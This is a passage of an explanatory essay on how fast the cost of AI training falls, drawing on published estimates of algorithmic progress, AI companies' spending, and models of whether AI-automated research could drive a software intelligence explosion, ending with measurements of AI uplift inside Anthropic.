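Part of that fall came from hardware. The price of computation has historically dropped by around 30 per cent a year, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* At that rate, cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 12 over the seven years. That leaves a factor of about 50 for better data, better training methods and code that makes fuller use of the chips. These improvements would therefore have cut costs by a factor of only about 1.75 a year, halving them every 15 months.

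### How fast the methods improve

Estimates differ widely even when hardware is set aside. Epoch AI's best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

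Experiments suggest slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for a gain of a factor of 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. A follow-up from the same project, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, puts the gain at a factor of 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. The last column below applies each rate to a training run that costs $1 million today.

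| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 | 18 months | $244,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 11 months | $108,000 |
| Ho and others | 2.8 | 8 months | $44,000 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 3.6 months | $1,000 |
| MIRI | 60 | 2 months | $5 |

The high estimates, which imply that a million-dollar training run would cost $5 in three years, are unreliable because they come from drawing lines through very few models. A single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. One of the more elaborate statistical estimates assumes that all companies have equally good methods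 at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements directly by removing features one at a time from a small modern network and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most features cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the tested improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the older design for language models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100, whereas Ho and others had estimated 22,000.

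Most of the missing gain may appear only in large training runs. In the loss curve $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}+E$, a method that lowers $A$ saves the same proportion of computation at every size. A method that raises the exponent from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$ makes the curve steeper, and its compute multiplier grows with the amount of computation $C$:

$$m(C)=\left(\frac{C}{C_{=}}\right)^{\alpha'/\alpha-1}$$

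Here $C_{=}$ is the amount of compute at which the old and new methods do equally well. If the new exponent is 20 per cent larger, the multiplier is 4 in a run that uses a thousand times $C_{=}$ and 16 in one that uses a million times $C_{=}$, so a small test run would miss most of the benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between more weights and more text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The first two gains, which depend on size, make up 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic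 scale.

If that is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions comes from using two of them with larger budgets. The measured rate also depends on the starting point. A Transformer with specialised blocks, like Microsoft's, appears to gain 63 per cent a year over the LSTM as budgets grow, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant factor of 2. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, which helps explain why nanochat's methods account for a factor of only 1.75 a year.

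However, the large factors rest on a long extrapolation. The biggest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. The team also did not test better training data. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Data and scale probably both matter, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

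### The price of running a finished model

Users care more about the price of an answer than about the cost of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Competition can also lower prices by reducing companies' profits. To limit that effect, the paper looked at open models alone and, after adjusting for falling hardware prices, found that the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

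That figure is easy to mistake for an estimate of training costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold improvement a year. All three imply halving times of six to eight months. But the price study measured the cost of using models and Epoch AI measured the cost of training them, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

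Developers can also lower training costs by accepting a higher cost per answer. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved the models about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. It also makes each answer substantially more expensive to produce, so a developer could report a large saving in training while its users pay more per question.

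Chips don't always get cheaper either. Todd reports that computing prices rose by 30 per cent over about four months in early 2026, after years of decline, and suggests demand for coding agents may be the cause. The hardware is still improving, especially for running agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

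### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending grows about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in future commitments by Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing.

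These sums include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate the cost of building models. But the cost of building them is almost certainly rising too. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if only half of that went to research and training, that half would exceed the $4.1 billion the company spent on both in all of 2025.

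Efficiency and spending rise together because developers use each saving to build better systems. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in the training compute of notable models by a factor of 4.1 a year. If methods also became 2.8 times more efficient each year over the same period, effective compute grew by a factor of about 11.5 a year. A developer that only wanted to match its existing performance could instead have cut its training costs by almost two-thirds each year.

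Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending on using the models also keeps rising, because computing costs are falling quickly but usage is growing faster. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, including the cost of future data centres and power.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

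| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Most of the compute for research and training goes to work other than the final training runs of the models people use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of this compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Final runs come to roughly 10 per cent of MiniMax's total spending and 7 per cent of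 Z.ai's, although the periods compared don't match exactly. Each company spent more than twice as much on experiments and other research computing as on staff.

The headline cost of training a model therefore leaves out most of the cost of developing it. The $73 figure for nanochat, for example, covers one run of a recipe that other people had already worked out.

### How much of the fall is due to AI help

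Costs were falling fast long before AI systems could do research. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 over the next seven years, halving every 15 months. Most of the period that Ho and others studied also came before language models could write useful code. People devised both the Transformer, in 2017, and the better rule for dividing computation, in 2022. Falling costs are therefore not evidence that AI systems are causing the fall, unless costs are falling faster than they would have without those systems.

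Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the best models of spring 2026 made researchers at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also needs computation, Todd thinks this would speed up AI progress overall by a factor of about 1.2. That would shorten an eight-month halving time to 6.7 months. After a year, the same result would cost 29 per cent of the original amount instead of 35 per cent. Published halving times range from 2 to 18 months, so nobody could detect such a difference in the cost data.

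nanochat allows a more direct count. Between late January and early March 2026, people cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a better dataset. RepoPilot, an automatic summary of software projects, gives a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March and attributes the last two entries to autoresearch, Karpathy's program for AI agents. The agents' factor of 1.22 is about 3 per cent of the total fall since 2019 on a logarithmic scale. But the agents had only ten days, and people had seven years. Some of the human contributors may also have had AI help.

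Savings from copying an existing model are harder to separate from improvements in method. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of training compute usually count only the student, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold improvement in method. Distillation lowers the fixed-capability cost for later developers, but it does not by itself give the leading developer a more capable model for the same money.

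Data also makes it hard to separate human ideas from AI assistance. Epoch AI suspects that better data drives much of recent progress. If it does, and language models filter and write a growing share of that data, AI systems lower costs in a way that a researcher's productivity doesn't measure, so Todd's 1.2 could be too low. The available evidence shows that hardware and human ideas drove most of the fall in costs up to about 2023. For the years since, nobody has published a breakdown that separates AI help from the rest.

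### More builders, and a longer lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. More developers can afford to reach a given level of AI performance, and the richest developers can reach higher levels than before.

Suppose one company has $1 billion for training and another has $10 million, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The small company can now build what used to cost $100 million, and the large one can build what would have cost $10 billion. The large company still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the small one. If the method works better at scale and makes the small company's training only three times as efficient, the large company has more than 300 times as much. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues conclude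 that better algorithms have benefited the largest developers most.

The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones shows both effects. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the closed ones, so access has spread quickly, and the companies that spend most have kept their lead.

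Efficiency alone can hardly explain such a short delay. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, and MiniMax, which releases open models, spent about $32 million over a slightly later period. That is a factor of 15. Solving the halving formula for time gives

$$t=h\log_2\frac{C_0}{B}$$

for how long a developer with budget $B$ must wait until it can afford what once cost $C_0$. With a halving time of eight months, MiniMax would wait 31 months. Even at Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10 a year, it would wait 14. Both sums cover several models, including video models in MiniMax's case, so this is only a rough check. It suggests that followers either improve their methods faster than the usual estimates or learn a good deal from the leaders.

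Followers can learn from published papers, rumours, distillation, or simply knowing that something is possible. If this saved them many experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 per cent when its Hailuo video models are excluded, although that figure is a lower bound. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours poorer companies much, because the leaders can also copy them, especially when the poorer companies' models are open, and researchers move in both directions.

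Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can use its capabilities without training a model themselves, and the main barrier becomes the cost of running it. If a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, first appears in a closed model, the only time to prepare may be before an open model with the same capability is released. Falling training costs also weaken legal limits based on compute, because a model can reach the same level of capability with less compute each year.

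## The argument that AI help will make costs fall sharply

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance was already falling fast when people did all the research. The argument that AI help will make it fall much faster has four premises:

1. AI systems can replace the labour of human researchers.
2. Labour limits the pace of progress more than the supply of chips for experiments does.
3. Each improvement makes AI systems better at research by enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.
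4. No essential step of the research stays with people.

If all four are true, better AI software does more research, which produces better software, and progress keeps speeding up even if nobody buys more chips. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, call this a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration". They measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given level of capability halves. If software progress accelerates, the fixed-capability cost therefore falls faster and faster.

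A single speed-up is not enough to support this argument. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one year, and that AI help caused some 80 per cent of the acceleration. After a jump like that, costs could keep falling at the new rate without accelerating further.

### Replacing researchers

AI agents already do much of the engineering and can run experiments that a person has specified well. The hardest objection to the idea that they can replace researchers altogether is that quantity may not make up for quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The usual economic models of research add everyone's work into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would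 do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same problem applies to copies of a mediocre AI system.

AI labour also has to be worth its price. In July, METR (2026) compared people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. The agent runs were preliminary, but they suggest that agents find some gains cheaply and then run out of improvements to find.

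Defenders of the argument can answer that each new model does tasks the previous one couldn't. Tadepalli estimates how fast the share of research that only people can do is shrinking, by combining METR's time horizons with the distribution of how long tasks take people. On a scale where anything above 1 is fast enough for an explosion, the estimate is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This suggests that the problem the objection raises is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one. But METR's tasks have results that someone can check, so the estimate is more convincing for engineering than for judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

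### Experiments need chips

One objection is that AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models the extreme version of this objection, in which progress in methods depends only on experiment compute. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, and adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would lead to no extra discoveries.

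Ryan Greenblatt gives labour more weight in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

$$\text{pace of software progress}\;\propto\;L^{0.55}\times E^{0.45}$$

Here $E$ is experiment compute and $L$ is labour, measured by how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. To double the pace with the same experiment compute, a company needs $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5, times as much labour.

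By this demanding measure, a company whose AI systems do 90 per cent of the work has not multiplied its labour by ten. Hiring ten times as many people would also have less effect than making the existing staff ten times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so doubling overall progress takes about 5.3 times the labour. Larger runs don't lower the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, so the relevant figure for that cost is the 3.5 times the labour needed to double software progress. Greenblatt estimates that AI help in the spring of 2026 was equivalent to about 1.6 times the labour, well short of both figures. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Greenblatt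 is very sceptical that a fortyfold increase in labour would only double progress.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. Doubling the pace would take 2.7 times today's labour in the first case and 10 times in the second. Company accounts point towards the second. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics, that an efficient company spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. The amounts that MiniMax and Z.ai spent on staff and on research computing outside final training runs would give labour an exponent of about 0.3. Two small companies with unusual costs are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that labour is the main limit.

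In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists often use another formula, called constant elasticity of substitution, in which one input may only partly replace the other:

$$\text{pace}=\left(0.55\,L^{\rho}+0.45\,E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Labour, compute and the pace all equal 1 today. When $\rho$ is close to zero, this is almost the same as Greenblatt's formula. The more negative $\rho$ is, the less labour can achieve without more chips. If $E$ stays at 1 while $L$ grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ falls towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of $0.45^{1/\rho}$. The table gives the pace of progress with today's chips for two illustrative values of $\rho$.

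| Labour compared with today | Greenblatt's formula | $\rho=-0.2$ | $\rho=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 54 | 2.2 |

If the inputs can't replace each other at all, extra labour adds nothing once every chip is busy, and the ceiling is today's pace. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* interprets the ceiling as a maximum speed that a company can't exceed, however many AI researchers it adds and however fast they think. A ceiling of 54 times today's pace would still allow a very large fall in costs. With a ceiling of 2.2 times, an eight-month halving time could not drop below about three and a half months unless the company got more chips.

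In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model the two replace each other easily, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, each is of little use without the other.

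Better researchers might also waste less compute. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs, stop hopeless runs early and test more ideas at small scale. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster but would still be limited by how long experiments take to run.

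*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary AI company with the usual chips but fewer researchers and much less time. The post argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with many very fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. This doesn't follow, because with $\rho=-1$, cutting labour to a tenth lowers the pace by 83 per cent, while multiplying it by ten only doubles the pace. A company short of researchers could therefore do badly even if there is a low ceiling on how much extra researchers can speed up progress.

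AI researchers with small experiment budgets could also overlook methods that help only at large scale, such as the Transformer. Davidson and James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues point out that in an extreme case, better software would add nothing until training compute caught up with it. They also suggest, more hopefully, that people found methods suited to large runs because they were building ever larger runs, and might have found other methods if compute had not grown.

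In practice, compute is growing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that tripling compute each year raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year under Greenblatt's formula. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour rose 3.5-fold, research input would be 5.1 times as large. But expanding compute takes a lot of money, and AI systems that do research need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Growth in compute could also slow for lack of power or capital, or because of local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Supporters of the argument can therefore reasonably expect AI labour to speed up research, but not to replace chips.

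### When ideas get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once, and Tadepalli notes that AI companies have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data. The next improvement usually takes more work. Economists describe this with a growth model:

$$\frac{\text{growth of }A\text{ per year}}{A}\;\propto\;R^{\lambda}\times A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the quality of the software and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, doubling the research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.4, doubling the quality of the software slows further progress by 24 per cent for the same effort, and if it is 0.8, by 43 per cent.

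A company with human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain the pace. If AI systems do the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises as the software improves if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

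Suppose the first doubling takes eight months and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The table shows how many months each doubling takes when $\beta$ is 0.4 and when it is 0.8.

| $\lambda/\beta$ | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 70 |

Six doublings lower the cost of a $10 million training run to about $156,000. This takes just under three years in one case, almost six in the other, and four when the ratio is exactly 1. Costs therefore keep falling even when the feedback is too weak for an explosion, but more and more slowly. When the ratio is 1.5, even infinitely many doublings take only just over five years in total, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good by then. Real software can't do that, so the equation can only describe the period before progress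 approaches some limit.

The ratio is also the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of $\ln 3/\ln 3$, or 1, on the dividing line. Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

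These figures are only as reliable as the estimates of how fast methods improve. If research effort triples each year, the lowest rate in the previous section, 1.6 times a year, gives a ratio of 0.4, while Epoch AI's best guess, 10 times a year, gives 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happens in 49 per cent of cases overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent also does not account for the compute bottleneck, because Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments.

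Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort a better model adds, rather than assuming that effort keeps pace with software. They measure models by Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that may not have made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, the gain is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, the gain is only 3 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

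Their conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast methods improve, though. If they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which a fourfold gain in productivity would already exceed but a 1.6-fold gain would not. The available evidence suggests that the feedback was still too weak in mid-2026, mainly because the fourfold figure is so doubtful, but the margin is small enough that this may not hold for long.

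### The steps that stay with people

Amdahl's law puts a limit on what partial automation can achieve. If a share $p$ of the work stays at its old speed and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/s}$$

Suppose a tenth of the work can't be sped up. Making the rest ten times as fast makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast makes the whole 9.2 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the whole would be only ten times as fast. The tenth that can't be sped up may be work only people can do, such as choosing a research direction, or work a company wants people to do, such as approving each change before the next experiment builds on it.

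The law assumes that nothing can make up for the missing tenth, which is often too strict. If people are slow to judge which of two experiments is more promising, AI systems can simply run both, provided there are enough chips. Tadepalli's model allows for this kind of trade. With unlimited AI labour, the limit is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how well one research task can stand in for another. At $\sigma=0$ this is Amdahl's limit of ten. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit when people keep a tenth of the tasks is about 370. The human share doesn't have to reach zero either. In this model some tasks always stay with people, and an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

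Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code gives a reason to reject the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their other work were a strict bottleneck, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Anthropic reports eight times as much per person, and Kwa's rough correction for wordier AI code reduces this to 4.4 times. The analysis is better evidence about how researchers spend their time than about what they discover, because they may also be producing code of little use now that it is easy and fun to write. In that case, research may have sped up far less than the increase in code suggests.

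Part of the software can also be the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that depends on two processes, only one of which AI systems can improve. If the two use equal amounts of computation at first, perfecting one only halves the total computation. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress may therefore accelerate for a while and then stall until AI systems learn to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

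### Four scenarios

The CSET workshop described four ways automation could unfold. In the "explosion" scenario, the boost from AI grows from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, and AI systems overcome each bottleneck soon after it appears. In the "fizzle" scenario, AI systems automate just as much of the work, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off. In the "Amdahl's law" scenario, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to come up with new research programmes, so progress stays manageable. In the "expanding pie" scenario, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, and people remain central.

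The last of these is the most serious challenge to Tadepalli's claim that the human share is shrinking, because it implies that the list of tasks keeps growing. A study of today's tasks would then show people becoming less necessary even if they were needed as much as ever for the work as a whole.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a summary of a paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives probabilities for how much AI progress would speed up once AI systems had completely automated AI R&D. There is about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. At the growth in effective compute given in the previous section, a factor of about 11.5 a year, three years of progress is a factor of roughly 1,500. If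 that progress took one year, the computation for a $10 million training run would cost less than $7,000 by the end of it.

The savings might also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely in narrow skills such as optimising code, where a program can check the result, than in abilities that need data from the outside world. The cost of matching today's best coding model could then fall sharply while the cost of a system that can run a factory barely changed. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far less data, and the savings would then spread to other abilities.

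Toner and colleagues found that evidence may not decide between these scenarios in advance, because both sides can explain away results they didn't expect. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic limit, while people who expect fast progress see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect slow progress can say that those were the easy ones. Current measurements also aren't precise enough to decide between the two formulas for labour and compute. With 3.5 times today's labour, Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 2.0 and the version with a ceiling of 54 gives 1.9.

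Forecasters are divided too. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. Whitfill and Cunningham, writing about their paper for METR (2026), list shortages of data and compute among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their calibration very loose.

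Tests could settle some of the disagreement before the outcome is known. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, although AI labour could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such tests could at least distinguish Greenblatt's formula from a ceiling as low as 2.2, since the two differ noticeably at 3.5 times today's labour.

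## What has been measured inside AI companies

Outsiders can only guess at most of the quantities in these models. AI companies know how many researchers and chips they have and how fast their unreleased AI systems are improving, and some of them published part of this information during 2026. Anthropic has published the most, on both uplift (how much AI helps its researchers) and acceleration (how much faster its AI systems are improving).

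### Counting code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

Neither figure measures how much human work Claude saved. A long routine file may take a programmer an afternoon to write, while a three-line fix can take days of searching for the bug. Engineers also still have to decide what to build and review what Claude produces.

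The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. People who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing 60 per cent more of it by hand. Anthropic says that its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and that the 20 per cent includes code that other software generates automatically. The 20 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much code people still write.

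Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's figure of 4.4 times corrects for wordier AI code, but even that may include work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of labour.

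Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May. Another Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. Even if the figure is right, it measures what the model can do and doesn't show how much faster the company works.

### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have done anyway, so it excluded extras like the 800 fixes. But it required people to imagine doing their current jobs without tools they now use all day. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

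Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in April that AI help was very unlikely to be as valuable as having the technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic published these figures days after filing to go public, when it had an obvious interest in looking productive.

People can badly misjudge their own speed. Between February and June 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do each of a set of their tasks with or without AI tools. With AI, the developers took about 20 per cent longer, but afterwards they thought it had cut their time by about 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes took 120 and felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Their error may have been smaller or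 larger, and the slowdown is weak evidence about the much better tools of 2026.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helped these developers most, so the data would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Comparisons with work done without AI are becoming difficult to run.

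Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with it. The same people's median estimates of how AI changed the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. One explanation is that AI saves the most time on low-value tasks. Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, close to when METR's trial measured a slowdown, although the trial involved different people.

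In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to support the claim that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. The later poll of 130 people was a decent size, but it still relied on people's guesses about themselves.

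METR's experiment with a fixed research task avoids both problems, because it measures results and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In the pilot, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, an uplift of 1.8. The task was to make a training script run faster, which is the kind of work current models do best, so the uplift across a researcher's whole job is probably smaller.

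### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

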